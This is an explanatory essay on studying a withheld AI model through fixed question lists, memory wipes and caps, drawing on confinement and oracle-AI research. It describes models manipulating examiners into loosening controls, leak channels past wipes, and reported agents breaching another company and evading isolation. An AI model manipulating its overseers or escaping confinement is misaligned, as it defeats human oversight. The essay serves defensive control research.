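# Studying a dangerous AI model through fixed questions and no memory

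## How the idea of restricted questioning arose

Restricted questioning is a proposed way to study an AI model that its developers consider too dangerous to use. The examiners write all their questions before they see any answers. They limit the number of questions and the length of the answers, and after each answer they erase anything the model could remember. This is meant to keep the model from getting information about how the examiners react to its answers, which it could use to influence them. The drawback is that the examiners cannot follow up on anything surprising.

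The three restrictions are older than the models people would now apply them to. A rule against memory appears in a 1973 computer security paper, and all three restrictions appear, separately, in a 2012 philosophy paper about machines far more intelligent than people.

### What it means to run a model

A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, consists mostly of weights, which are billions of numbers, set during training, that determine how the model turns an input into an output. The weights are stored as a file that does nothing until a computer runs an input through them, a process called inference. The model then produces a probability for every possible next piece of text. Software picks one piece, adds it to the input, and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete.

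The prompt is the input that a person supplies. The context is everything the model can draw on while it answers, apart from what training stored in its weights: the prompt, any earlier exchanges in the same session, the model's own answer so far, and any documents or search results that software has added. Ordinary inference leaves the weights unchanged, so if a chatbot picks up on Friday a remark that its user made on Monday, the remark is in the context or in notes that software saved and put back there. Wiping the context therefore returns the model to the same starting state before the next question. Stateless querying means wiping the context after every query, where a query is one input together with everything the model does until the wipe.

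An unreleased model can still do harm, because its developers run it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) states that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow with the models' capabilities. The statement followed a break-in at another company, Hugging Face, by OpenAI's own agents. Those agents acted through machines, and a model that can execute code and reach a network can do damage without anyone reading its output. Isolating the model prevents such damage, at least in principle. But a model can also have effects through the people who read its answers, and isolation cannot prevent these because researchers have to read the answers to study the model. An answer can mislead its reader about the model, or persuade the reader to do something on the model's behalf, such as loosening the isolation.

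Suppose an examiner questions a model about shutdown for an hour a day over three weeks, all in one long context. In the first days the model produces several arguments against strict controls: that they are unfair to it, that a flaw in the test makes the results worthless, and that a freer model could speed up cancer research. The examiner ignores the complaint about fairness and dismisses the point about cancer research, but she asks a string of interested questions about the flaw in the test. By the second week the context holds a detailed record of what interests her and what she concedes under pressure, and a capable model can tailor its next answer to it. By the third week she may be telling colleagues that they should relax a control, believing that her reasons are entirely her own.

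Nothing in this story requires changing the model's weights or giving it access to anything but text, though whether a given model would behave this way is an empirical question. Wiping the model's memory after each answer would destroy its record of the exchange, but the questioner's reactions could still reach it through the wording of her next question. Writing all the questions beforehand would prevent that, and a cap would limit how much the model could write to her in total. These three measures would not stop an argument that would sway almost any reader at first sight.

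### A program that must not remember

The wipe has the longest history. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) considered a program, the customer, that passes its data to another program, the service, which somebody else owns. A modern example is a firm that runs its payroll through another company's tax software. The service may fail to do what its owner advertised, or it may leak the customer's data to its owner. Lampson set the first problem aside because he saw no general technical remedy short of certifying the program, and because the customer at least has the wrong outputs as evidence. A leak generally leaves no sign, and he called the problem of preventing one the confinement problem.

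He listed the leaks he could think of, starting with memory. A service with memory can collect data while the customer is using it, wait until its owner calls it, and then hand the data over. Other leaks on the list are less direct. The service might encode the data in the bill, or open and close files in a pattern that a second program reads as a stream of bits. It might also vary its load on the machine in a way that a program running alongside can detect.

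Lampson's first rule therefore required a confined program to be "memoryless", meaning that it could not keep information from one call to the next. He thought this was quite easy to enforce on most systems of the time. Also banning the program from calling any others would be enough to confine it, but he judged this quite impractical. He preferred to let the customer determine everything the service sends through its remaining channels, including the bill. Where enforcing this takes too many resources, a customer who can tolerate some leakage may accept a limit on the capacity of the hidden channels. A bill in a suitably restricted form carries only a few bits or tens of bits.

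Lampson's rules also involve memorylessness and a bound on capacity, but they have a different aim. They do nothing to protect the customer from the service's output, which the customer reads freely. In a study of a dangerous model, that output is the hazard. A persuasive falsehood would count as bad performance, a problem Lampson set aside. He noted that the victim of bad performance at least keeps the evidence, but this helps little when the victim finds the evidence convincing. Lampson's service collects information from one caller and reports it to another, whereas the model in the three-week example collects information from its examiner and uses it on that same examiner. Lampson also had no reason to restrict what the customer asks or when the customer decides to ask it, so his note contains no precursor of the fixed question list.

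Yampolskiy (2011) applied the word to AI in *Leakproofing the singularity*, where he defined an "Artificial Intelligence Confinement Problem" and proposed a protocol for more secure confinement. He hoped only that it might delay the harm from a superintelligent system while people benefited from the system.

### Three proposals for an oracle

In *Thinking Inside the Box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) asked how people might control a superintelligence that acts in the world only by answering questions, which they called an Oracle AI. They do not cite Lampson, so the resemblance between some of their proposals and his rules probably arose because the problems were similar.

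In a shorter companion paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, Armstrong explained why an oracle may not be safe. A sealed box does nothing against social engineering, the manipulation of people into giving access or help, and he cited role-plays in which a person playing the boxed AI had talked his way out. An advanced oracle, he wrote, "could guess the weaknesses of each individual" and find the arguments that would convince that person to grant it power. This is the three-week examiner's problem with a much stronger model. Armstrong did not specify whether the oracle would guess these weaknesses by watching a person's reactions or from a general understanding of people. The difference matters because a memory wipe removes only what the system has learned by watching.

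Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom advised against long undirected conversations with the oracle and proposed limiting its answers. In the companion paper's example, the oracle may reply only "yes", "no" or "undetermined". Each reply carries at most about 1.6 bits of information (the base-2 logarithm of 3), so a hundred replies carry at most about 158 bits, roughly what a computer uses to store twenty typed characters. Armstrong expected this to make a social engineering attack take considerably longer, though it would not rule one out. He also noted that an oracle allowed to state a probability to three significant figures has more room for a hidden message, but its users may need fewer follow-up questions.

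Armstrong recognised that throttling does not prevent a model's answers from steering the people who act on them, even if the answer is only "yes". This danger is smaller if nobody puts the answers to practical use, as in a study whose only object is the model itself, but it remains because the examiners will still make decisions about the model based on its answers.

The 2012 paper also proposed that the oracle's controllers publish a list of questions before anyone designs the system. A study could settle the list later, because fixing it at any time before the first answer keeps the examiners' reactions out of the questions. Publishing it before the design stage also prevents any quirk of the finished system from influencing the choice of questions, but whoever writes the list must do so without knowing what the system will be like. This is awkward for people who want an oracle to solve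 practical problems, and worse for researchers, who often learn what to ask only by seeing a strange answer.

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom credit the philosopher Toby Ord with the idea of resetting the oracle to its starting state after each answer. They regarded the reset as a narrow precaution. In the companion paper, Armstrong ranked it as the most useful of three further measures, ahead of both running the oracle inside nested simulated machines and restricting the information it receives. He reasoned that a reset prevents certain types of long-term plan from emerging. The qualification "certain types" seems right, because a reset stops plans that require the system to remember what it tried earlier. It doesn't stop a plan that fits inside a single answer, and it might not stop one that every fresh run would arrive at independently.

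The authors also allowed operators to feed an earlier answer into the next run. This is sensible for users who need to finish long work in stages, but it weakens the reset more than it may appear to. The earlier answer can carry a message to the next run, and the operator's choice of which answers to carry forward also shows what the operator found worth keeping. For examiners who want to conceal their reactions, the allowance reopens a path by which a reaction to one answer can affect a later one.

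Sarma and Hay (2017) later gave a different reason for the reset. In *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI*, they listed it among five control methods and wrote that it would prevent "long-term social engineering" through manipulated answers. They also reprinted the passage about guessing each individual's weaknesses. Their reason is much closer to the worry about the three-week examiner. However, the paper is about mathematical software and gives the reset a single line, with no experiment and no estimate of how much manipulation depends on memory. The claim is plausible, but the paper gives little reason to believe the effect is large.

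These proposals also had a different aim from the study of a dangerous model. Armstrong and his colleagues wanted useful answers from an oracle, so for them the drawback of a restriction was that it made the oracle less useful. They could choose among their measures and combine them with physical barriers, random checks on the answers, or several oracles that answer the same question without contact with each other. For an examiner who wants to understand the model, the drawback is that each restriction removes some way of finding out what the model is like.

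### Withheld models in 2026

Laboratories now study models that they hesitate to release. In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available, largely because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws, and gave a limited set of partners access for defensive security work, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). The company held a 24-hour review before wide internal use, out of concern for its own infrastructure. Staff then tested the model for weeks, partly through "high-context interviews", which are close to the opposite of restricted questioning. In the summer OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for successful outputs) for two weeks on the latest models that it meant to deploy. It also paused inference in its research clusters for runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. By 1 September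 it had restarted its largest held-back run, and it planned to limit the most advanced cyber capabilities of its Astra model to a group of testers at first, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). In November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models and had moved the early training of its next one from November to January, a step he called proactive, as reported in Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Anthropic had also postponed the full internal deployment of a frontier model, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model*. The safeguards that OpenAI names are monitoring, alignment and security measures, which mainly concern what a model might do with tools and networks. They do not include a fixed question list, a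 memory wipe after every answer or a cap on questions, and no laboratory appears to have published a protocol that combines all three.

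## Four kinds of exchange between examiner and model

The memory wipe and the fixed question list both restrict what an answer can depend on. The wipe keeps earlier exchanges from the model, and the fixed list keeps earlier answers from influencing the questions. An examiner can use either, both or neither, which gives four kinds of exchange to compare. The cap doesn't affect the comparison because it limits how much the model writes, not what its answers depend on.

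Some notation makes the comparison exact. The questions are q₁, q₂, q₃ and so on, and the answers are a₁, a₂, a₃ and so on. Rₜ₋₁ is the record of every question and answer before question t. The model's weights are w, and uₜ stands for the random numbers that software draws to pick the pieces of text in answer t. The function f calculates an answer from these inputs. The function g represents how the examiner arrives at her next question, including everything she noticed, liked or dismissed in the record.

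| | Adaptive questions | Fixed questions |
|---|---|---|
| **Model remembers** | Conversation: qₜ = g(Rₜ₋₁) and aₜ = f(w, Rₜ₋₁, qₜ, uₜ) | Questionnaire: qₜ fixed before a₁, and aₜ = f(w, Rₜ₋₁, qₜ, uₜ) |
| **Model does not remember** | Series of fresh chats: qₜ = g(Rₜ₋₁) and aₜ = f(w, qₜ, uₜ) | Full protocol: qᵢ fixed before a₁, and aᵢ = f(w, qᵢ, uᵢ) |

An ordinary chatbot session is a conversation, and so were the examiner's three weeks of questions about shutdown. In a series of fresh chats, the examiner opens a new chat for each question but decides what to ask after reading the last answer. In a questionnaire, the examiner pastes a prepared list into a single chat, one question at a time and without comment. The full protocol uses a prepared list and a new context for each question. Many automated benchmarks already work this way, though the people who run them usually want comparable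 scores rather than protection from the model.

Information theorists met the same distinction when they studied a sender who can see what has arrived at the other end of a line. Amblard and Michel (2009), in *Relating Granger causality to directed information theory for networks of stochastic processes*, follow the information theorist James Massey in splitting the joint probability of a sequence of inputs and outputs into two factors. With questions as inputs and answers as outputs, the split is:

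p(all questions and answers) = ∏ p(qₜ | Rₜ₋₁) × ∏ p(aₜ | Rₜ₋₁, qₜ)

The symbol ∏ means multiplying together the terms for all values of t. The left-hand product, which Amblard and Michel call the feedback factor, describes how the questions arise. If it does not depend on earlier answers, there is no feedback. The right-hand product describes how the answers arise, and the model is memoryless if this product does not depend on the record. Each condition concerns a different factor, so either can hold without the other, and the table uses them as its two axes.

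Examiners can treat a model's answers one by one only if the model has no memory and their questions don't depend on its earlier answers. *Forget BIT, It is All about TOKEN* (2025), which summarises Massey's 1990 paper, states that the formula p(a₁, …, aₙ | q₁, …, qₙ) = ∏ p(aₜ | qₜ) holds if and only if both conditions do. Suppose a memoryless model answers the first question "yes" or "no" with equal probability, and the examiner then asks about shutdown after a "yes" and about cancer research after a "no". Anyone who sees that her second question is about shutdown knows that the first answer was "yes", but the formula still gives that answer a probability of one half.

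### The argument from two premises

The case for the full protocol can be put in two premises and a conclusion.

1. The examiners fix all the questions before the model produces its first answer.
2. Each answer depends only on its own question, the frozen weights and fresh randomness.

Therefore, no answer can depend on how anyone reacted to another answer.

An examiner's reaction to answer 3 cannot change answer 7, which depends only on question 7, the model's weights and a set of random numbers. Question 7 existed before answer 3 did, the weights have not changed since the start, and the random numbers are generated independently of the examiner. With the same random numbers, answer 7 would be the same word for word however she reacted to answer 3. The same reasoning applies to any other pair of answers.

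This argument holds whatever the model wants and however clever it is, from a small model that can barely finish a sentence to a superhuman persuader. The examiners don't have to conceal their reactions and may discuss the answers openly, provided that nothing they say gets into a later query. But the premises must be true of the machine and the study in question. For instance, the model must actually be frozen. If developers trained it on the examiners' ratings between two queries, a reaction could reach the next answer through the weights, even with an empty context and an unchanged list.

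### Fresh chats with a returning examiner

Dropping the fixed list while keeping the wipe gives a series of fresh chats. This may look like most of the protection for much less trouble, since the model forgets everything and the examiner can still follow up. But substituting her choice of question into the formula for the answer gives:

aₜ = f(w, g(Rₜ₋₁), uₜ)

The record has come back into the answer by way of the examiner. She carries the memory.

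Suppose the three-week examiner wipes the context every evening. On the second day, after reading the model's first arguments against strict controls, she opens a fresh chat and writes, "Shutdown tests may be worthless if the scoring can't distinguish an obedient model from one that is pretending. How would you fix that?" The model has no record of the first day, but her question reveals which argument interested her, how much of it she has accepted and what vocabulary she now uses for it. A capable model can continue the argument from there. She doesn't mean to report her reactions and may not notice that she is doing so.

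*Computing with Agentic Oracles* (Wang, 2026) offers a formal counterpart in a theory of programs that consult an AI system. Even if the system remembers nothing, a program can keep the full transcript and send the relevant parts back with each new query. Wang proves that such a program can reproduce the behaviour of a system with memory, provided that the program's designer knows exactly how the system with memory works and that it is built on the same memoryless system. So a model's lack of memory does not in general limit what the model and its questioner can do together.

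The examiner in a series of fresh chats does at least pass on less than a full record, and information theory offers a way to measure how much. Tsur, Sabag and colleagues (2026), in *Directed Information*, trace the idea to Hans Marko, who in the 1960s modelled a "dialogue" as two processes that influence each other, and who applied his measures to the interaction of two monkeys. Massey later defined directed information, which counts only what flows from one sequence to the other. As Amblard and Michel show, the total statistical dependence between inputs and outputs is the sum of a flow forward and a flow back. For an examiner and a model, the flow back is:

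∑ I(qₜ; a₁, …, aₜ₋₁ | q₁, …, qₜ₋₁)

Each term is the number of bits that question t reveals about the earlier answers, beyond what the earlier questions reveal. Separating the two flows matters because a strong correlation may come entirely from the examiner. If the model ignored its questions and answered with coin flips, and the examiner copied each answer as her next question, the two sequences would match almost perfectly even though no information had flowed from the questions to the answers.

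If the examiner asks a fixed list of questions, they carry no information back to the model about how she reacted to its earlier answers. If she chooses each question from eight written beforehand, each choice can carry at most three bits, because log₂ 8 = 3. If she writes questions freely, there is no similarly small limit. But the number of bits is a poor guide to danger, because the model can learn from a single bit that she is starting to agree with it.

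### A questionnaire in one session

The conclusion still holds if the model remembers earlier exchanges, as long as the list of questions is fixed. In a strict questionnaire, the context contains only the prepared questions and the model's own answers, neither of which includes the examiner's reactions. A weaker premise can therefore replace the no-memory premise: each answer depends only on the fixed questions, the earlier answers, the weights and fresh randomness.

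The examiners lose the separation between answers. The model can introduce a claim in answer 2 and rely on it in answer 9. It can also keep a false story consistent and use the questions so far to work out what the study is about. It can do all this without knowing how a reader responded, and it has more room for a long argument.

The wipe also has the practical benefit of limiting the effect of an examiner's departures from the list. During an open session, she may thank the model, clear up a misunderstanding, or repeat a question because the first answer annoyed her. In a questionnaire, such a slip stays in the context for the rest of the session, whereas under the full protocol it could affect only the answer to the query that contained it.

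### The memory rule for the Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) adopts a strict version of the memory premise in its design for a "Scientist AI", a system that would explain and predict the world without acting on it. Each query goes to a "fresh instance", whose output depends only on that query. Any mechanism that processes a long input starts again from the beginning at each query, and two identical queries give identical results. A language model in the full protocol meets a slightly looser condition because it samples its text. Two identical queries give the same probabilities for each possible answer, but the answers may differ.

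They base the rule on their account of agency. They argue that an agent needs intelligence, some means of affecting the world, and goal-directedness, which is a preference for one outcome over another. The preference is arbitrary because the system could just as well have had the opposite one, so the system needs a persistent state to keep track of which it has. If someone fed the Scientist AI's outputs and new observations back into its next query, it could update its knowledge from call to call and keep track of its situation. They think this would turn it into an agent.

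A user could also build the loop outside the model. Bengio and colleagues describe a program that repeatedly asks the Scientist AI what an agent would do to achieve some goal, carries out the answers, and perhaps includes the results in the next question. The predictor is unchanged from their design, but the program around it makes the whole system an agent. This is a series of fresh chats with software in the examiner's place, and it fails as a safeguard for the same reason.

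So the memory rule supplies only the second premise of the argument, and the first depends on whoever asks the questions. The 2025 paper recognises that a hidden agent inside the system might reconstruct its situation from "the bits of the question". It recommends leaving out any reference to the AI or, where that is impossible, asking about a hypothetical world in which the AI is disconnected. This may keep a query from revealing the system's own circumstances to it, but does little to keep a follow-up question from revealing information about the person who wrote it.

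*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, a later paper by Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), applies the idea to training as well. It requires that the effects of deployed predictions never generate training updates or influence which predictor the developers select next, so those effects cannot shape the predictor's weights. Bengio and colleagues add that their guarantees cover only the predictor and do not rule out its use as part of an agentic system.

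Much of this may not carry over to a dangerous model. The Scientist AI is meant to have no goals, and its designers remove memory partly to keep any from forming. A model under study may already have goals from its training, stored in its weights, which wiping its memory does not change. According to the 2025 paper, instruction tuning and reinforcement learning typically make language models goal-directed. Running a fresh instance of such a model for each query blocks one route for feedback but does not turn the model into a harmless predictor.

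### An oracle with a hidden state

The opposite of a fresh instance also has an exact definition. In the theory of computation, an oracle is a source that a program can consult without seeing how it works. In August 2026 Wang distinguished two kinds of oracle. In a stationary oracle, every question q has a fixed probability distribution over responses. The oracle may contain several models or look things up by a set procedure, but asking q again draws from the same distribution.

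Wang's "agentic" oracle has a hidden state h and may have access to an environment in a state e, such as a set of files. Each query produces a response r together with a new hidden state h′:

(r, h′) ~ Π(q, h, e)

Here Π is a probability distribution that depends on all three inputs. The caller sees r but not the hidden state h′, which the oracle carries into the next call. The same question can therefore have different response probabilities on different days, because the hidden state can change between calls. Wang's term also covers an oracle that pursues a goal or acts on an environment within a single call, but the hidden state is what matters for feedback.

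Wang studies these oracles because they can save money. Commercial providers charge for text by length, and a stationary oracle needs the caller to resend the history with every query, whereas an oracle with a hidden state can store it. This is useful to someone who wants help with a large piece of software, but for an examiner, stored history is the problem that the wipe is supposed to solve.

Wang also states when an agentic oracle behaves like a stationary one. It must have only one possible hidden state, no changing environment may affect it except through the query's contents, and its internal workings and resources must stay the same from call to call. These conditions usefully expand the second premise to cover things that a person who wipes only the chat would miss, such as a saved file or a software update halfway through the study. Examiners can look for a hidden state by repeating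 a question at several points in their list and comparing the answers. If the answers drift by more than chance would explain, something has changed between queries. Consistent answers are weaker evidence that nothing has changed, because a hidden state might affect only the answers to other questions.

### Hard cases

Some studies are hard to place in the table, such as those that follow a branching plan written in advance. For example, the examiners might plan to ask question 2a if the first answer mentions shutdown, and question 2b otherwise. This breaks the rule against adaptive questions even if nobody changes the plan afterwards, because the question the model receives still depends on an earlier answer. The examiners have fixed g, but the premise requires them to fix the questions themselves. Wang's programs are also of this kind, since their instructions are fixed from the start but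 select each query based on the responses so far.

A branching plan leaks less than free conversation. If a simple word search decides the branch, no live human judgement is involved, and a choice between two versions of a question carries at most one bit. But if a person decides whether the answer "seems evasive", the branch reveals her judgement to the model. Larger trees also leak more. With a yes-or-no branch after every answer and a different question for every possible history, the twentieth question could reveal up to 19 bits, though the examiners would have to write 524,288 versions of it. For a small tree, the examiners can easily turn the plan back into a fixed list by asking both 2a and 2b every time and ignoring the one that turns out not to matter.

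A scripted conversation is easier to allow. Suppose the examiners write five messages beforehand, send them one after another in a single context, and wipe the context at the end. A query lasts until the wipe, so the five messages can count as one input sent in instalments. Both premises hold between this query and the others. Within the query, the model answers a fixed questionnaire and can build on its earlier replies. The script may include lines such as "That's a good point, please go on." The model may take this for approval and press the point further, but the line was written before the model made any point, so the model learns nothing from it about what a reader actually thought. The whole script should still count against the cap, since five replies in one context leave more room for persuasion than one.

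Whether a long task with tools counts as one query depends on what the tools can reach. A model that spends six hours repairing a program gets a lot of feedback, because each test it runs shows whether the last repair worked, but this feedback comes from a machine. The task is still one long query, and the argument applies, as long as no examiner's reaction enters and the machine returns to exactly the same state before the next query. If the model can leave a file where a later run will find it, the second premise fails even when the later run starts with an empty context, because the file serves as memory. Read-only access is not enough if the model can read a folder where examiners keep their notes. If a supervisor approves or refuses each action, her decisions are reactions, so the task counts as a conversation.

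A second study, designed after the examiners have read the answers from the first, still satisfies both premises on its own. No answer in the second list can depend on a reaction to any other answer in that list. But the two studies together are adaptive, because the examiners remember the first set of answers and use them to write the second list. It is hard to see how a research programme could avoid this altogether. In the 2025 Scientist AI paper, Bengio and colleagues describe science as a cycle in which data suggest theories, theories suggest experiments, and the experiments produce new data. The guarantee therefore applies to one round at a time. With two hundred questions in a single list, reactions to the answers cannot influence later questions, but with ten lists of twenty, each written after the examiners have read the previous answers, they have nine opportunities to do so. If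 the developers also retrain the model between rounds in response to what they found, reactions can affect the model as well as the questions.

### What one answer or a shared set of weights can still do

The conclusion concerns how a model's answers depend on examiners' reactions, but an answer can be harmful without depending on them. A model can learn from its training data what tends to persuade researchers and put its best argument in its first reply. Examiners also remember earlier answers, even though each run has no access to the others. If a hundred runs make the same case for loosening a control, an examiner reads the last one remembering the other ninety-nine.

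Misleading answers could easily occur together, because every answer comes from the same weights. Multiplying the chances that each answer is misleading treats the answers as independent for a given model, but the examiners don't know which kind of model they have. Suppose they think it equally likely that the model always misleads them about shutdown and that it never does. Before they read any answers, each one has a one-half chance of being misleading. If the answers were unrelated, the chance that ten in a row would mislead them would be 1 in 1,024. The actual chance is one half, because either all ten mislead or none do. Separate runs may also coordinate without exchanging messages, but this example doesn't require that. Asking the same question in a hundred fresh contexts measures how often the model gives a certain answer, but that answer may be false every time.

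## Wiping the context between queries

An examiner can argue that no answer depends on her reactions only if the model starts every query from the same state. The weights are frozen, so she has to clear only the software and storage built around the model. RAND's *Memory Management, Delete When Able, Encrypt or Purge Stored Prompts and Results*, a page of security guidance, recommends that operators disable, encrypt or purge stored memory once they no longer need it, so that dangerous queries, private data and old tool outputs do not resurface. An examiner has a harder task than most operators, because a single overlooked store could carry information from one query to the next.

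### Where state can persist

The conversation history is the easiest part to clear, because the examiner only has to open a new context. Examiners are more likely to overlook text that the software adds automatically. Hidden instructions often include the date, for instance, and the software may carry a profile of the user from one chat to the next. Examiners can catch these additions by logging the exact text that reaches the model and comparing it with the question on their list.

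Cached computations are less visible. As a model reads, it computes numbers for each token (a word or part of a word), and the software stores them in a key-value cache to avoid recomputing them for every new token. If two queries open with the same instructions, a server may reuse the first query's numbers for that opening in the second. These numbers depend only on the shared opening and the weights, so a correctly working cache carries no information about the earlier answer. Reusing them can still change the rounding, because the software may add numbers up in a different order. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) gives an example in which a model processes 128 tokens in four blocks of up to 32. If 80 of the tokens are already in the cache and the software handles the other 48 separately, it needs five blocks. Examiners can avoid this by switching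 off the reuse or restarting the server between queries. Both take extra computing time, but a capped study has few queries to run.

Memory and retrieval stores can bring back earlier exchanges after the context is wiped. Software saves the exchanges in a database, searches it for passages that resemble the new question, and pastes them into the new context. Examiners can disconnect the database or empty it after each query. RAND lists encryption as an alternative, but it helps only if the software that assembles the context has no key. If a study needs a reference library, examiners can give every query the same read-only copy, fixed before the first answer.

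Files are also fairly simple to clear if they are on a machine that the examiners control, because the examiners can save an image of the machine before the study and restore it after every query. They cannot do this to a service that somebody else operates or that many runs share. If a model can post to a website, change a calendar or send a message, the result will still be there when the next query begins. In July 2026 about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were meant to be isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a store outside their runs, according to a report for the evaluation organisation METR by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. It is safest to give the model no outside services. Where a task needs one, the examiners can build a private copy for each query and destroy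 it afterwards, though a copy of a complicated service may behave differently from the original.

Transcripts that enter training data are the hardest to deal with, because the information ends up in a model's weights. The model under study is frozen, so this doesn't affect the current list of questions. But if the developers train a successor on the transcripts, it may learn what examiners ask, and if the files include scores or comments, it may also learn how examiners reacted. Deleting the files after training won't remove what the successor learned. Examiners can keep transcripts away from training systems and store their own comments separately. They have much less control once they publish, since developers gather training text from the web, and a later model could learn from a paper on the study which answers the examiners had found convincing. Withholding the paper would prevent this,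 but then outsiders couldn't check the study.

### Other queries in the same batch

Even after all this clearing, other queries can affect an answer. A server usually groups queries that arrive together into a batch, and the size of the batch can change an individual answer.

The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits. With only three digits, for example, 1,230 plus 23.4 comes to 1,250. Because of rounding, the order of the steps in a sum can change the result. On an ordinary computer, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. Running a language model involves many long sums, and the low-level programs that calculate them, called kernels, may split a sum differently when the batch size changes. The resulting difference is tiny and usually has no effect. But when two tokens are almost equally probable, it can change which one ranks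 first, and the rest of the answer then continues from a different word.

Engineers have disagreed about why the order of the sums varies. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, point to the many threads that a graphics processor runs in parallel, whose timing can change the order of execution. Thinking Machines Lab quotes their explanation and argues that it is incomplete. The lab repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics processor and got the same result each time, down to the last bit. When a model answers a query, the timing of the threads typically has no effect on the sums. The results vary because the batch size changes with how busy the server is. This helps examiners, who can control batch size much more easily than thread timing.

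Thinking Machines Lab also measured the effect on whole answers. It gave a large Qwen model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, a setting at which the software always picks the most probable token. This should have produced the same answer every time, but it produced 80 different answers, and the most common appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's place of birth, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". When the lab switched to batch-invariant kernels, which add up each query's numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

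The differences can extend to whether an answer is right. Yuan and colleagues ran four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters under twelve configurations of two types of graphics processor, two numbers of processors and three batch sizes. They too always picked the most probable token. For one reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of working before it answers, accuracy on 30 competition maths problems had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the configurations. The length of its answers to a given problem had an average standard deviation of about 9,000 tokens. On another maths benchmark, over 90% of that model's answers diverged when it calculated with a common 16-bit number format, compared with 2.2% with 32-bit numbers. These figures probably overstate what a batch can do in a careful study, because they also reflect hardware changes that examiners could avoid. With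 only 30 problems, a single answer also shifts the accuracy by more than three points. The effect persists, though. *God Does Not Play Dice*, a paper of October 2026, describes how current servers still change the batch around an unchanged request, and it makes batch invariance a condition for accepting new kernels that language models help to write.

So the premise that an answer depends only on its question, the weights and fresh random numbers is, strictly, false of an ordinary server. The formula for the full protocol needs another input:

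aᵢ = f(w, qᵢ, uᵢ, bᵢ)

Here bᵢ is the batch in which query i ran. If bᵢ depends on traffic from strangers who know nothing of the study, it acts as another random number, and the conclusion about feedback still holds. If the examiner reacts to answer 3 by starting fifty other jobs on the same server, answer 7 may come out differently as a result. But the model has no obvious way of learning anything from this, because query 7 contains the same text as before and the model cannot compare its answer with the one it would have written in a smaller batch. One run might also affect another by writing a long answer and so staying in the batch longer, much as a program on Lampson's list of leaks signals by varying its load on a machine. It is hard to see how the other run could detect such a signal from rounding errors in its own calculation.

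Mixture-of-experts models need more caution. They send each token to a few of many sub-networks, called experts, which may have room for only a limited number of tokens. *DiFR* (2025) notes that the experts a token uses can then depend on which other texts the server is processing. When that happens, the content of other queries, and not just their number, can affect an answer. Thinking Machines Lab states that batch-size effects do not come from information leaking between requests, but that statement is about rounding and does not cover experts running out of room.

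The remedies are known and don't slow the model too much. Batch-invariant kernels slowed one of Thinking Machines Lab's tests from 26 seconds to 42, about 61.5%. LMSYS, the group behind the serving program SGLang, built its own version, and *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports a slowdown of 34.35%. A study with a few hundred queries can more simply run them one at a time on a fixed machine. If the examiners want the model to sample its text rather than always pick the most likely token, they also have to record the seed, the number that starts the random number generator. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) distinguishes the seed, which controls the sampling, from batch-invariant kernels, which control the arithmetic. Examiners who study a model's activations, the internal numbers it computes, may have less to worry about, because *Same Probe, Different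 Numbers* (2026) reports that batch size leaves activations at the prompt's positions largely unchanged.

Exact repetition also lets the examiners test their wipe. After the study, they can run each query again on a freshly installed machine with the same seed, software and type of processor. If an answer matches word for word, nothing left over from earlier queries altered it. A mismatch means that something differed between the two runs, and the examiners can look for it. *DiFR* describes a similar check for customers who want to know whether a provider really ran the model it advertised. The rerun gives a persuasive model no extra chance to influence anyone, because software can compare the two texts without a person reading the new one.

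### Asking the same model again

Besides protecting the examiner, the wipe lets her ask the same model a question again without it remembering its earlier answer, which she could never do with a human witness. Fortnow, Rompel and Sipser, in *On the Power of Multi-Prover Interactive Protocols*, illustrate the value of this with two suspects whom Scotland Yard is questioning about a bank robbery. If the suspects are innocent, separate rooms help them, because matching stories are more convincing when neither suspect could hear the other. The examiner can make the same comparison with one memoryless model by questioning it in as many separate sessions as she likes.

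A logic problem called 3-SAT shows how much this can achieve. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses about variables that can each be true or false. Each clause has three conditions, such as "x₁ is true, or x₂ is false, or x₅ is true", and at least one of them must hold. The formula is satisfiable if some assignment of values to the variables satisfies every clause.

Suppose the model falsely claims that a formula with 100 clauses is satisfiable. The examiner picks a clause at random and asks for the values of its three variables in three separate runs. Each prompt contains the formula and the name of one variable, with no hint of which clause she picked. The run that receives x₅ doesn't see the other two questions and can't adjust its answer to them, so the model's answers amount to a fixed table with one value for each variable. No table satisfies the whole formula, so at least one clause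 fails, and each random pick has at least a 1 in 100 chance of finding a failed clause. The chance that 300 picks, which take 900 queries, all miss is at most 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The examiner can make all 300 picks before seeing any answers, so this method works with a fixed list of questions.

If she saves queries by asking for all three variables in one prompt, the model can satisfy any clause, because it only has to make one of the three conditions true. It might give x₅ as true in one clause and false in another, depending on what each clause requires. If she only checks whether each answer satisfies its clause, a false claim passes all 300 times.

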